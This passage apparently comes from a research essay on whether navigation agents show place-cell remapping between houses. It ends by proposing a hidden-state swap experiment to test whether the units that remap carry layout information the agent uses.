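None of these papers also analyses remapping in the agent it tests. Wijmans and colleagues leave open whether their agents have grid cells, and they do not compare unit tuning between houses. Lin, Yiu and Leibold probably come closest. They recorded place fields that shifted with the goal and then disrupted place-like units, but their agent needed extensive retraining to adapt. The best evidence from tuning therefore comes from different networks than the best evidence from behaviour.

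The blind agents would be hard to analyse with ordinary rate maps. They receive their coordinates as an input, so a unit could have a stable place field just by responding to that input. The coordinates start from zero wherever the agent begins, so the unit's field would be at the same distance and direction from the start in every house.

A more interesting experiment would swap the activity that differs between two houses at the same coordinates. The experimenter could let the agent explore houses A and B, record its hidden states at matching coordinates, and find the part that differs. While the agent is in house A, the experimenter could then replace only that part with its counterpart from house B. If the agent began to steer around walls that exist only in house B, the part that remaps would contain information about the layout. If the agent's behaviour didn't change, that part might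 only identify the house, or the agent might not be using it.
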